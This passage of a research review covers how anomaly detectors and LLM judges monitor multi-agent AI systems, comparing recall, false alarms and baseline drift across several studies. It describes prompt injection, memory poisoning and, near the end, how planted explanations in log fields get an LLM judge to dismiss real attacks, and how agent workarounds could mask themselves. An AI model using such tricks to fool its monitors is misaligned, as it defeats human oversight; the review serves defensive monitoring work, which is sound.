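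When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. It was still poor at checking the reply itself. The program had added one of four invented promises to some replies. The model always flagged one of these promises but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 cases. A smaller model with 8 billion parameters flagged all 100 correct runs, which would make it useless as a monitor. A judge's recall therefore means little without its false-alarm rate on comparable normal runs.

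Statistical detectors and LLM judges catch partly different faults. In Dubey's tests, a judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash caught every agent that had wandered off its task, but only 18% of those working from corrupted context. The statistical monitor caught all the agents with corrupted context in the same runs. Combining the two kinds of score can help a little. In Advani's customer-service runs, a weighted average of XGBoost and a judge raised AUROC from 0.834 to 0.855. Since a judge costs far more per run, an operator could run a detector on every trace and send a judge only the flagged traces and a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, the judge would never check the traces whose semantic faults the detector missed.

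### Agents that coordinate without making mistakes

Both main studies use groups of agents but score each run or action separately. The stock-market results cover one simple kind of emergent behaviour, since a loop between two agents within a run would count as a cycle. Neither study tests whether a detector can recognise coordination among many agents that each do their task correctly.

Such coordination has little chance to develop in these experiments. In Pathak and colleagues' study, each run handles a separate request, and in the puzzle rooms, the agents have fixed roles and take turns. Neither study measures features of a larger group over time, such as how synchronised its agents are or what share of them is in the largest cluster, so they also don't test masking by a large group that changes together.

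The labels would even lower the score of a detector that found coordination. Suppose the planners in fifty rooms could read one another's notes and began to copy the same order of puzzles. If that order worked in every room, the script would label all their choices as successes, and a detector's flags on this convergence would count as false alarms. A suitable test would need labels for groups instead of actions. Researchers could get these by running the same agents with and without access to one another's messages, and then check whether a detector can tell the two groups apart.

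## Experiments with detectors calibrated on normal runs, before and after the system changes

The stock-market and puzzle-room experiments used the same agents, tools and language models in testing as in training. In deployed systems, all of these can change. Several studies have fitted detectors only to good runs, and some have also measured how well the baseline still works after a change.

### Learning to reconstruct normal runs

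*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that scores the combined log of a group of agents instead of judging each agent separately. The monitor records seven types of event: the start and end of the application, the start and end of each agent's work, calls to language models, calls to tools, and errors. Most platforms for building agents can supply these events, and the researchers used CrewAI and LangGraph.

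The monitor turns each run into two sequences. One has 35 numbers for each agent's turn, such as its duration, tokens, tool failures and repeated actions. The other has an embedding of 384 numbers for each reply from the language model. Each sequence goes to its own *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. Both autoencoders learn only from normal runs, so they should rebuild normal runs well and unusual ones badly. The anomaly score is the size of the error in the rebuilt input. A third autoencoder combines both kinds of information by working on the codes from the other two.

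Solomon and colleagues tested the monitor on seven applications with three to five agents each, including a trip planner and a team that analyses home inspections. For each application, they collected more than 2,000 normal runs, then tested the monitor on 100 normal and 100 faulty runs. They built two of the applications to provoke hallucinations (invented facts) and biased answers, and staged attacks in the other five. In *direct prompt injection*, the user's request contains malicious instructions. In *indirect prompt injection*, the instructions are on a web page that an agent visits. In these tests, they led the agent from link to link. In *memory poisoning*, the attacker puts false information into a database that the agents consult.

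The table shows accuracy when the agents ran on GPT-4o mini. Half of the test runs were faulty, so guessing would give 0.50.

| Fault | Activity features | Text | Combined | GPT-4o as judge | False-alarm rate, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 12% |
| Bias | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 33% |
| Direct injection (average of three) | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 24% |
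| Indirect injection | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 6% |
| Memory poisoning | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 65% |

The autoencoders did best on indirect injection, which added many steps to a run. Memory poisoning was much harder to detect, because the agents did their usual work with false information. Detectors in the stock-market and puzzle-room studies also caught structural faults more reliably than semantic ones.

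The text-only detector performed better overall than the combined one in Solomon and colleagues' tests, although they call the combined detector the most stable of the three. If each of the three direct injections counts separately, the text-only detector's average accuracy is 0.77, compared with 0.75 for the combined one. Its accuracy never falls below 0.61, while the combined detector does slightly worse than guessing on memory poisoning. Feeding both kinds of feature into a single autoencoder raised accuracy on memory poisoning to 0.72 but lowered it on hallucinations to 0.68.

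The combined detector flagged 27% of normal runs on average, and the choice of threshold probably contributed to this. The researchers picked the threshold with the best F1 score on a separate set of runs, half of which were faulty. With that many failures, false alarms lower the F1 score only a little. Picking the threshold this way also required labelled failures, so the monitor is one-class only in its training.

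As a second check, a language model read the log of each run the detector flagged and could overrule the flag. This cut the false-alarm rate by about 60% on average. Recall also fell, sometimes by a lot, although Solomon and colleagues describe the loss as slight. When attackers gave the trip planner false information, the false-alarm rate fell from 27% to 7% and recall fell from 90% to 75%.

### Rewording a prompt and adding a tool

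Solomon and colleagues then changed the trip planner without retraining the monitor. In one test, they reworded the description of an agent that acts as a local expert but kept the meaning the same. In the other, they gave the agents a tool for checking the weather.

| Trip planner | Recall | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 25% | 0.85 |
| Reworded description | 90% | 27% | 0.82 |
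| New weather tool | 100% | 89% | 0.56 |

The rewording made little difference. With 100 normal runs, an increase from 25% to 27% is two extra false alarms, which could easily be chance. The weather tool made the monitor useless, because it now flagged almost everything. (The reported precision for this row, 0.502, would imply a false-alarm rate of 99%, so one of the two figures must be wrong, but the conclusion is the same either way.)

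A new tool can affect every run, which probably explains the size of the effect. Its description may lengthen the prompts, and each call adds a step and some unfamiliar text. Several of the monitor's 35 activity features measure prompt length, steps and tools. The runs had changed, but harmlessly, and the flags no longer separated faulty runs from normal ones.

Solomon and colleagues recommend retraining after a change like this. They report that it takes about five minutes on a graphics processor, or just over an hour without one, but they don't report how well the retrained monitor performs. Collecting the data is more work than the retraining itself. The original training used more than 2,000 normal runs, and an operator would have to collect new ones that include the weather tool.

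Other results in the paper suggest that retraining does not always restore the old performance. The researchers built the trip planner on both platforms and trained a separate monitor for each. Against the false-information attack, the combined detector's accuracy was 0.82 on CrewAI but 0.68 on LangGraph, while the text detector's was 0.87 on CrewAI and 0.90 on LangGraph. Changing the agents' language model from GPT-4o mini to o3-mini, with a separate monitor for each model, raised the accuracy of the activity features on biased answers from 0.59 to 0.81. After a major change, an operator may therefore have to reconsider which features to use as well as refit the detector.

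### Why a run that stops early is hard to detect

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studies *silent failures*, in which the agent does not complete its task but nothing crashes and the operator receives no error report. Such failures leave very little for any detector to measure. The paper's collection of these runs, SILENT-Bench, is based on τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves a simulated airline or shop customer. A run succeeds if the database ends in the correct state, whatever the agent told the customer.

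In one airline run, the agent looked up the customer's details and transferred them to a human colleague without making the reservation change the task required. Every tool call worked and the agent was polite throughout. Most failures in SILENT-Bench are omissions like this one. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs and found only 66 in which an action had made the goal unreachable. In the rest, the agent could still have completed the task when it stopped.

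An omission is hard to detect because each recorded step can be normal and the anomaly is the missing steps. It leaves no repetition for a loop detector to find. The researchers built a loop detector that counted repeated tool calls and transitions, and it gave a score above zero to 27% of the failed runs and 14% of the successful ones. The ending is also an unreliable clue, since some τ-bench tasks require no change to the database and a successful run can end with the same polite transfer as a failed one. A detector that looked for typical giving-up phrases had an AUROC of only 0.59.

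A language model that reads the transcript has the same difficulty. Naagarajan and Streif asked Mistral-Small-24B whether each run had failed, and it answered yes for 99% of them. Ranking the runs by the probability it assigned to "yes" gave an AUROC of 0.43, no better than guessing. They tried only one model and one prompt. Detecting failures would be much easier for a judge that could inspect the database and was given the task's requirements.

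### Distance from successful runs

Naagarajan and Streif's own detector uses the model's *activations*, the numbers that a language model computes internally while it processes text. For the main agent, Llama-3.1-8B, the detector records 4,096 of them just before each step. It then calculates how far they are from their usual values:

zₜ = ‖(hₜ − μ)/σ‖ / √d

Here hₜ is the list of activations before step t, and d is its length. μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each activation over the steps of trusted successful runs. A run's score is its highest zₜ. Ordinary logs do not contain activations, and companies that sell access to their models generally do not provide them, so this detector is mainly an option for operators who run an open model themselves.

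The researchers compared it with detectors that need only the log. The main test had 660 runs, 64 of them successful. When they scored a successful run, they left it out of the reference.

| Signal | AUROC, all runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript length | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Repeated calls and similar text | 0.67 | | |
| Tool sequences not seen in successful runs | 0.62 | | |
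| Text embedding, distance from successful runs | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Activations, distance from successful runs | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The text embedding did better within each type of task than over all runs together. An operator without access to activations would therefore lose less than the first column suggests if they kept separate baselines for airline and retail requests.

The test also provides little evidence about highly capable agents. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model and failed 90% of these tasks. A stronger agent would fail less often, and perhaps in other ways.

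### Comparing a detector with run length

Step count, which takes one line of code to compute, beat every other signal in an ordinary log. Failed airline runs tended to be longer than successful ones because the agent tried more things before giving up. A complicated detector could therefore reach an AUROC of 0.74 on the airline runs just by responding to length, but it would then do no better than chance on the retail runs, where failed runs were slightly shorter.

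The activation detector takes the highest score of any step, so a long run has more chances of a high score even if each of its steps is normal. When Naagarajan and Streif removed the part of each score that transcript length could predict, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.68, and the text embedding's fell from 0.55 to 0.54. The activations therefore contain information beyond length, but length accounts for part of their advantage over the text embedding. The researchers did not repeat this adjustment with the number of steps, which predicted failure better than transcript length did.

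They also tested the detectors on runs without tool errors, which left 73 failures and 62 successes. The AUROC was 0.62 for activations and 0.58 for text, and only the activation result was clearly above chance. They consider 0.62 the honest figure to report for failures with no surface signal.

A similar problem affects methods that try to identify the step where a run went wrong. By convention, SILENT-Bench places an omission at the step where the agent gave up, which is usually the last. A rule that always named the last step was right in 96% of failed retail runs without using their content, while the activation method was right in 12%. On failures where a replay confirmed the harmful action, the rule did little better than picking a step at random. Naagarajan and Streif therefore propose reporting how much a method gains over the best rule that ignores the content. On that measure, six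 of ten published results on another collection, Who&When, show a clear gain.

### When the simulated customer changes

In some of the runs, GPT-4o played the customer. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced it with an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, the AUROC of the text embedding fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while that of the activations rose from 0.781 to 0.810. The agent had not changed, and the embedding covered only the agent's side of the conversation, so the customer's messages must have affected the embedding through the agent's replies.

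The detector had a new baseline for each version of the customer, so outdated reference data did not cause the fall. With the new customer, the agent's successful and failed runs were more similar by this detector's measure. The sample was small, with 21 successful runs before the swap and 13 after it. The fall also varied across tasks, and the text embedding still had an AUROC of 0.745 on airline tasks with the new customer.

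Agents in a group often reply to each other. If the shop's owner moved the planner to a new language model, the analyst's replies to it could change, and a text detector for the analyst might become less accurate even though nobody had changed the analyst. None of these experiments tests this directly.

### How many steps remain after a failure begins

To stop a faulty run, an operator needs an alarm before it ends. Dubey measures this at a fixed false-alarm rate, with the threshold set so that about 5% of healthy validation runs exceed it at any step.

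Dubey's monitor uses a CUSUM to accumulate its prediction errors over the run. Dubey compared it with a simpler detector that has no memory and measures each step's distance from normal steps. Over 1,002 injected failures, the advantage of the monitor with memory depended on how many steps were left after the failure began:

| Steps left after onset | Advantage in detection |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 9 percentage points |
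| 4 to 8 | 14 percentage points |
| 9 or more | 40 percentage points |

A short run may not contain enough unusual steps for a CUSUM to reach its limit. The omissions in SILENT-Bench are an extreme case, since a run that fails by stopping has no later steps that could add evidence.

Run length can also make a monitor appear to transfer badly. With a separate baseline for each model, Dubey's monitor detected 57% of failures in long runs by a Qwen agent, but only 38% in runs by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Gemini runs had a median of four steps left after the failure began, compared with eight for Qwen. Among failures with similar numbers of steps left, the detection rates were almost equal, at 56% and 53%.

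The same factor limited the monitor on AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs from another research group. Its AUROC there was 0.745, but when allowed to flag 5% of healthy runs, it detected only 4.8% of failures. In 61% of the failures, at most three steps were left after onset, and the monitor detected none of these. It detected 51% of those with at least nine steps left, but they made up only 7% of the failures.

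The monitor did much worse on failures that arose naturally than on injected ones. Thirty runs at a high randomness setting produced 11 failures. In seven, the agent stopped without giving an answer, and three contained invented figures. The monitor's AUROC on these runs was between 0.31 and 0.42, so it tended to score healthy runs as more anomalous than failed ones. Eleven failures are too few for a firm estimate, but the result is a reason not to assume that detection rates for injected failures will hold in practice.

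### Permitted paths and explicit checks

A baseline can also be a set of rules about the order of tool calls. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns such rules from normal runs. Its main example is a clinic's assistant that looks up a patient's symptoms, analyses the description and then recommends departments. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and in normal runs the assistant recommends them in either order. *TraceAegis* therefore puts all the departments on one level, below the two analysis steps. It treats tools on the same level as interchangeable but requires the levels to follow in order.

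A new run has to pass a structural check and a semantic check. The structural check would flag a run that recommended orthopaedics before looking up the symptoms. The semantic check would flag one that followed a permitted path but sent a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. Liu and colleagues tested the method on healthcare and procurement agents, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal cases for each, and report F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.96. They made the abnormal cases themselves by breaking either the order of calls or their logical connection, the two things the method checks. This probably makes the task easier than finding unknown faults, as with the cycle label in the stock-market study.

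Learned paths should be more robust than distances to some changes. A reworded prompt or a new language model would not matter as long as the agents call the same tools in the same order. A new tool would still cause alarms, because no permitted path contains it, but each alarm would identify the tool, and the operator could add it to the rules. The rules can also become too permissive, because by design new data can add relations between tools but never remove them. A faulty path in the training runs therefore stays permitted until somebody deletes it.

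Checking runs against permitted paths is also unlikely to reveal an omission, because successful runs can take the same path as the agent that looked up an airline customer and then transferred the call. SILENT-Bench tested a rough equivalent of the structural check, a detector that looked for unfamiliar tool sequences. Its AUROC was 0.62, lower than the step count's.

An operator who knows what a task requires can check for it directly. Dubey wrote one check that recalculates a run's stated total from the tool results, and another that confirms that the agent made every required call. Together they caught 96% of failures without flagging any of the 63 healthy runs. On the same runs, the statistical monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 11 healthy runs (17%). Because the checks depend on the task and not on the agent's behaviour, a new model does not make them outdated. After a change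 from Qwen2.5 to Llama 3.1, the unadjusted checks caught all 110 failures and flagged none of the ten healthy runs. But somebody has to write them for each task, and they cannot find unexpected types of failure.

### Transfer across tasks, tools and models

The table compares the effects of four changes with the detector's old baseline and with a new one. Solomon and colleagues tested the change to the tool, Dubey tested the change to the agent's model, and Naagarajan and Streif tested the other two.

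| Change | Before | After, with old baseline | After, with new baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tool | 25% false alarms | 89% false alarms | not reported |
| Different model for the agent | not reported | AUROC 0.527, 75% false alarms | AUROC 0.885 |
| More randomness in the agent's replies (activations) | AUROC 0.818 | AUROC 0.793 | AUROC 0.814 |
| Different model for the customer (text) | AUROC 0.805 | not reported | AUROC 0.547 |

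Changing the model gives the clearest evidence that a baseline can become invalid. Dubey calibrated the monitor on Qwen2.5 7B and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks, tools and types of injected failure. The monitor performed at chance until Dubey recalibrated it on Llama's own healthy runs. Moving from the 7B to the 3B version of Qwen2.5 also reduced it to chance, but a new baseline raised the AUROC only to 0.556. The smaller model's failures may have been harder to detect.

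The false-alarm rate depends on the threshold, but AUROC does not. If a new tool raised every run's score by the same amount, the AUROC would not change, although most normal runs might now lie above the old threshold. The small loss of AUROC after the change in randomness therefore does not show that the old threshold still worked. The trip planner's monitor may still have ranked runs well despite its 89% false-alarm rate. If so, the operator could move the threshold with perhaps a hundred new normal runs, without retraining. Solomon and colleagues did not report AUROC, so we cannot tell whether the ranking survived.

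The evidence on transfer between tasks is weaker. Naagarajan and Streif found that a reference from one type of customer-service task failed to transfer to the other type in a smaller set of runs, but worked almost as well on it in a larger set. They still advise calibrating each deployment separately. Dubey's monitor ranked runs usefully on AFTraj-2K, but its 5% threshold detected almost nothing. On ATBench, another outside collection, the monitor had a similar AUROC (0.779) and detected 31% of unsafe runs. Detection on ATBench ranged from 51% for actions that exceeded the agent's permissions to 4% for inaccurate information.

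The number of normal runs needed for a new baseline depends on the detector. A neural network such as the one in *LumiMAS* may need thousands. The activation detector only needs a mean and a standard deviation for each number, and its AUROC stayed above 0.80 when Naagarajan and Streif reduced the reference from 21 successful runs to five. An operator could therefore recalibrate it soon after a change.

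Right after a change, however, nobody may know yet which new runs succeeded, so some failures are likely to get into the new reference. Naagarajan and Streif tested this by adding failed runs until they made up 30% of the reference. The AUROC hardly changed for the activations (0.842 before, 0.849 after) but fell from 0.857 to 0.753 for the text embedding. They attribute the difference to what each baseline averages. The activation baseline averages single steps, most of which are normal even in a failed run. The text baseline averages one embedding per run, so every failed run adds its giving-up phrases to the average. A text baseline built from single steps might be less sensitive to failed runs in the reference, but they did not test one.

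## False alarms in theory and in deployed monitors

In most of the experiments described so far, at least a fifth of the test cases were anomalous. Deployed agents probably fail less often. A detector with the same recall and false-alarm rate will then raise mostly false alarms.

### Precision when anomalies are rare

Suppose that a detector scores N runs. With base rate b, recall r and false-alarm rate f, it flags rbN anomalous runs and f(1 − b)N normal ones. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives the precision, and N cancels:

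precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

The stock-market results of Pathak and colleagues show how much the base rate, b, matters. In their test set, 62% of the runs were anomalous. The table shows how each detector would perform if only 1% were, by applying its recall and false-alarm rate (for k-means, 84 of about 271 normal runs) to 100 anomalous and 9,900 normal runs. Pathak and colleagues did not report the figures for the 1% base rate.

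| Detector | True alarms | False alarms | Precision at 1% | Published precision at 62% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.95 × 100 = 95 | 84/271 × 9,900 = 3,069 | 3% | 83% |
| Isolation forest | 0.97 × 100 = 97 | 63/271 × 9,900 = 2,301 | 4% | 87% |
| SVDD | 0.96 × 100 = 96 | 9/271 × 9,900 = 329 | 23% | 98% |
| XGBoost | 0.97 × 100 = 97 | 1/271 × 9,900 = 37 | 73% | 100% |

The detectors have not changed, but there are now 99 normal runs for every anomalous one, so a reviewer would have to read about 25 of the isolation forest's alerts to find one real anomaly.

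The ratio of true to false alarms is (r/f) × b/(1 − b), where r is recall, f is the false-alarm rate and b is the base rate. At a base rate of 1%, b/(1 − b) is 1/99, so at least half of the alarms are true only if recall is at least 99 times the false-alarm rate. With a recall of 97%, the false-alarm rate must be about 0.98% or less. As a rule of thumb, most alarms will be false unless the false-alarm rate is below the base rate.

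Small test sets cannot establish such low rates. XGBoost's 73% precision depends on a single false alarm in 271 normal runs. The 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate runs from about 0.01% to 2%, so its precision at a 1% base rate could be anywhere from about 33% to 99%. To show with the same confidence that a rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 normal runs with no false alarms.

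The objection comes from research on network intrusion. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) cites Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on the base-rate problem and Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson's 2010 paper on the pitfalls of using machine learning for intrusion detection.

### How many alerts a day

An operator also needs to know how many alerts to expect. If a monitor scores 1,000 agents once an hour, it produces 24,000 scores a day. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% gives 24 false alerts a day.

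The number of false alerts depends on what the monitor scores. The same 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs, so scoring every pair every hour at the same 0.1% false-positive rate would raise almost 12,000 false alerts a day. Scoring only the whole group each hour would raise about one every six weeks. For individual agents, running ten independent detectors on each agent-hour, each at 0.1%, would increase the daily total from 24 to about 240.

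False alerts also tend to come in bursts, because agents share models, tools and workloads. If a provider's service fails for an hour, hundreds of agents may retry at once. An average of 24 false alerts a day could therefore mean a handful on most days and several hundred on a single day. Merging alerts that occur together would leave reviewers with fewer to check, and a coordinated change in behaviour would then also appear as one large alert.

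Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* describes a survey in which just over half of the respondents said their organisations typically needed at least four hours from detecting a behavioural anomaly to finishing the investigation and repair. If each alert took four hours of one person's time, 24 alerts a day would occupy 12 people full time. But respondents were reporting elapsed time, and reviewers can often dismiss a false alarm quickly. At ten minutes each, one person could review all 24 in half a working day.

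### Standard detectors on a simulated company's logs

There are no public false-alarm figures from deployed monitors that use k-means, DBSCAN or an isolation forest on groups of language-model agents. The nearest evidence comes from security monitoring of people, devices and services.

Canale simulated a company with 200 employees and 23 internal services, modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. The simulation generates 415,040 log events a day from 35 sources. Canale added 26 types of attack, such as a stolen login or a service that suddenly reads far more data than usual, and legitimate activity that resembles them, such as nightly backups and emergency repairs.

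Reviewers can read only a limited number of alerts, so Canale ranks each monitor's alerts by score and measures recall up to the point where false alarms exceed ten a day. The table compares this recall with each monitor's results at its own threshold.

| Monitor | False alarms a day | Recall | Recall within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | 14,000 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Hand-written signatures | 4,640 | 0.73 | 0 |
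| Behaviour baselines | 317 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Isolation forest | 270 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Combined signals, weighted by rarity | 30 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| The same, with tuned rules | 11 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| The same, with tuned rules and links between entities | 19 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The isolation forest scores each person, device, service, task or machine hourly and flags any hour that scores above the 99.5th percentile of the training scores. It had the lowest recall at its own threshold and was the slowest of the conventional detectors, at 44,000 events a second. Canale recommends a pipeline without it. The sequence model flags any event that is not among the ten most likely to follow the previous two, which produced about one false alarm for every 30 events.

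The test may understate the isolation forest's performance. One of its features is the share of events outside 07:00 to 20:00, but the forest learned from only 12 hours of data, so its baseline could not cover a full day. Detectors without a statistical baseline also raise false alarms. The signatures had the highest recall in the table but raised 4,640 false alarms a day.

### Combining weak signals

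The last three monitors in the table do well because they pool evidence. Each signal gets a weight

w = s / (1 + n/10)

where s is its score and n is the number of times a day that its rule fires. A signal with a score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.73 if its rule fires once a day, but only 0.08 if it fires 90 times. The monitor keeps a running risk R for each entity, which every new signal raises to 1 − (1 − R)(1 − w) and which halves every six hours. An alert requires a risk of at least 0.7, and either two different signals or one with a weight of at least 0.5. The rare signal passes on its own. Ten of the frequent ones in quick succession bring the risk only to 0.57. With a milder discount for frequent rules, recall was the same but there were 290 false alarms a day instead of 30.

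The discount hides whatever becomes common, which is a problem for detecting emergent behaviour. When Canale added 300 new harmless programs a day to the simulation, the signal "first run of an unknown program" became routine, and recall on attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 0.70 to 0.05. A workaround that spread through a group of agents could mask itself in the same way, by lowering the weight of its own signal.

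The results for links between entities are more encouraging for group monitoring. In the last row, a signal about one entity also adds 40% of its weight to the entities it interacts with, except through hubs with more than 150 neighbours. To test these links, Canale removed them and kept the signals the same. With at most ten false alarms a day, recall on attacks that crossed several layers of the company's systems fell from 0.81 to 0.62, while recall on attacks within a single layer barely changed (0.66 to 0.63). An operator could link agents through the messages they exchange, if the log records those messages.

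Other results suggest caution about the 0.71 in the table. Canale had written ten of the attack types only after tuning the rules, and the tuned monitor with links found 97% of the attacks of the earlier types but 30% of those of the later types. Recall also fell when there were ten times as many people and ten times as much traffic. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, the recall of one of the better monitors dropped from 0.62 to 0.32, because ten times as much background activity could now trigger false alarms.

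The simulation also includes about 35 attacks a day on a company of 200 people, far more than a real company would expect. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include a staged attack, the isolation forest found 34% of the attack cases while raising 3,700 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, Canale's monitors raised only one correct alert among them. These records came from one log source, so there was little other evidence to combine.

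### An isolation forest as a filter

CrowdStrike, a security company, uses an isolation forest in a more limited role. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (Drew, Brautbar and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for misuse of the company's own platform, for instance by an intruder who logs in with a stolen account and switches off detections. The forest gives an anomaly score to events that could serve such misuse, using features such as those of the user's browser, network address and employer. The monitor drops events that score below a cut-off and ranks the rest by a second score, which combines the anomaly score with risk factors that the company's investigators have graded from "somewhat good" to "extremely bad".

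Drew and colleagues added the graded factors because unusual events are often harmless. Their example is a rare corporate VPN, which raises the anomaly score although nothing is wrong.

A stricter cut-off reduces the workload but also lowers recall. On historical data, the filter kept all of the known malicious events when it passed on 20% of events, but only 40% of them when it passed on 2.5% or less. Suppose that 100 of a million events are malicious. At 20%, the filter passes on 200,000 events, including all 100 malicious ones, which raises the base rate from 0.01% to 0.05%. At 2.5%, it passes on 25,000 events, including 40 malicious ones, which raises the base rate to 0.16%. The higher base rate makes the later steps easier, but the filter has discarded 60 malicious events.

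The whole monitor found 39% of 28 known cases of misuse, compared with 4% for the company's existing high- and critical-level alert rules. Drew and colleagues tuned the weights of the second score on the same data, so this figure may be too favourable. A five-month trial on new data is better evidence:

| | New monitor | Existing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | 173 | 1,925 |
| True | 23 | 71 |
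| Precision | 13.3% | 3.7% |

The high- and critical-level rules had missed 19 of the 23 cases. Still, almost seven of every eight alerts from the new monitor were false. The rules also found more cases in total, because investigators reviewed eleven times as many alerts from the rules as from the monitor. The trial cannot measure recall because nobody knows how many cases both systems missed.

### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

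Google applies a similar design to AI agents. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, the service reads the logs and traces of agents in three layers:

1. Statistical and small machine-learning models look for outliers and thin out the ordinary traffic.
2. A reasoning step examines each flagged session, gives a verdict and explains it in plain language.
3. A closer analysis goes through the individual tool calls of a session and their parameters.

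Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* adds that the first layer scans all traffic, the second uses a language model for reasoning, and the service is in private preview. The service works only for agents that are built with Google's development kit and run on its platform. Their operators must also record the text of prompts and replies, which OpenTelemetry's conventions omit by default.

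Google illustrates the layers with an agent that looks up a shop's inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the same tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails, and the session breaks no explicit rule. The first layer flags the session because the calls are numerous and repetitive. The language model then classifies the exchange as systematic scraping and reports a critical finding of resource exhaustion with a probability of 95%. It recommends limiting or blocking the tool for this user.

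Whether that finding is correct depends on who the user is. The user might be a competitor copying the catalogue or an employee checking inventory. Google is working on a way for customers to define anomalies for their own business in ordinary language and test the definitions on past traffic.

The listed threats include some emergent behaviour, such as endless loops and retries that amplify one another across agents. Neither the overview nor the press account gives the recall, the false-alarm rate or the number of alerts, so outsiders cannot yet judge how well the service works. Its second layer examines sessions one at a time, so it would probably detect a loop within one session more easily than a behaviour that spreads through many ordinary-looking sessions.

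### Why two stages help, and what the filter loses

An example with invented rates shows the advantage of adding a language model to a filter that takes little compute. Suppose 24 of the 24,000 agent-hours a day from above are anomalous. The filter and the language model each have a recall of 90%, but the filter has a false-alarm rate of 5% and the language model has one of 2%.

| Set-up | Agent-hours the model reads | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
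|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 0 | 21.6 | 1,199 | 2% | 90% |
| Language model only | 24,000 | 21.6 | 480 | 4% | 90% |
| Filter, then language model | 1,220 | 19.4 | 24 | 45% | 81% |

The combination cuts the amount the model has to read by 95%. It also has far higher precision than either method alone, because a normal agent-hour now causes a false alarm only if both methods flag it. The two false-alarm rates multiply to 0.1%.

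That multiplication assumes that the filter and the model make independent mistakes. In practice, the model may be more likely to wrongly flag a normal hour that the filter has also flagged. If the model wrongly confirmed 20% of the filter's false alarms instead of 2%, there would be 240 false alarms a day and precision would fall to about 7%. An operator should therefore measure the model's false-alarm rate on normal records that the filter has flagged, rather than on all normal records.

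The recalls of the filter and the language model also multiply. The filter drops 2.4 anomalous agent-hours a day, and no improvement to the language model can recover them. These losses are systematic, consisting of anomalies with ordinary feature values, such as a wrong number in a run of normal length or the shop's queries to the backup database.

Sending the model a random sample of the dropped records would reveal some missed anomalies, but slowly. In the example, a 1% sample is about 228 agent-hours a day and would contain a missed anomaly about once every six weeks. An operator who wants to estimate the miss rate sooner could stage some faults and count how many the filter passes on.

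### When the language model dismisses real attacks

In Canale's two-day simulation, the detectors and the combination of signals reduced about 422,500 events a day to 85 alerts for the language model, or 0.02% of the events. Each call to the model cost between $0.0008 and $0.009. At the higher price, 85 calls cost less than a dollar, while calling the model for every event would cost about $3,800 a day.

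The model received up to 25 events behind each alert, as well as facts such as a person's role and usual working hours. It could close an alert as harmless if its stated confidence was at least 0.7.

| Set-up | False alarms a day | Attacks found, of 73 | Attacks lost by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined signals only | 32.7 | 39 | |
| With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 22 | 17 |
| With Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 27 | 12 |

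Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also removed every alert for 31% to 44% of the detected attacks. A team that tracked only the number of alerts would miss this loss.

An attacker can increase these losses by writing into the fields that the model reads. Plain commands such as "classify as benign" rarely worked. Invented explanations worked better, such as a claim that an engineering team had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent repair. Canale had another model rewrite such texts after each failure, and within eight attempts Flash-Lite dismissed 56% of the attacks that it had otherwise caught. Gemini 4 was more resistant, dismissing 17% within four attempts. AI agents write much of their own log, including the reasons for what they do, so a judge could dismiss a harmful workaround because the agent had explained it well. Advani's customer-service tests also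 suggest this risk, since judges tended to accept confident closing messages.

Canale's remedy is to limit what the model may decide. In the recommended pipeline, rare and severe signals and all alerts with a risk of at least 0.9 go straight to human analysts. The model can close other alerts only if its confidence is at least 0.9. In three simulations, the pipeline's detectors found 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of these reached the analysts whatever the model concluded. Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25 and reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day, but it lost four attacks in three further simulations. Limiting the model makes it less likely to dismiss attacks that the detectors have found, but doesn't help with those they miss. The detectors found only 14 of 81 attacks of types that Canale had not used for tuning, compared with 113 of the other 128.

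### The same behaviour with and without permission

Some false alarms would remain even with perfect measurements of behaviour, because harmless and harmful cases can look identical. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) study such pairs while trying to find AI agents that employees run on company computers without approval. These agents typically keep a connection to a remote service open and run commands, but so do software installers and administrators' scripts. Canale and Soulis define an agent's *behavioural twin* as the same program connected to a service that is not an AI model.

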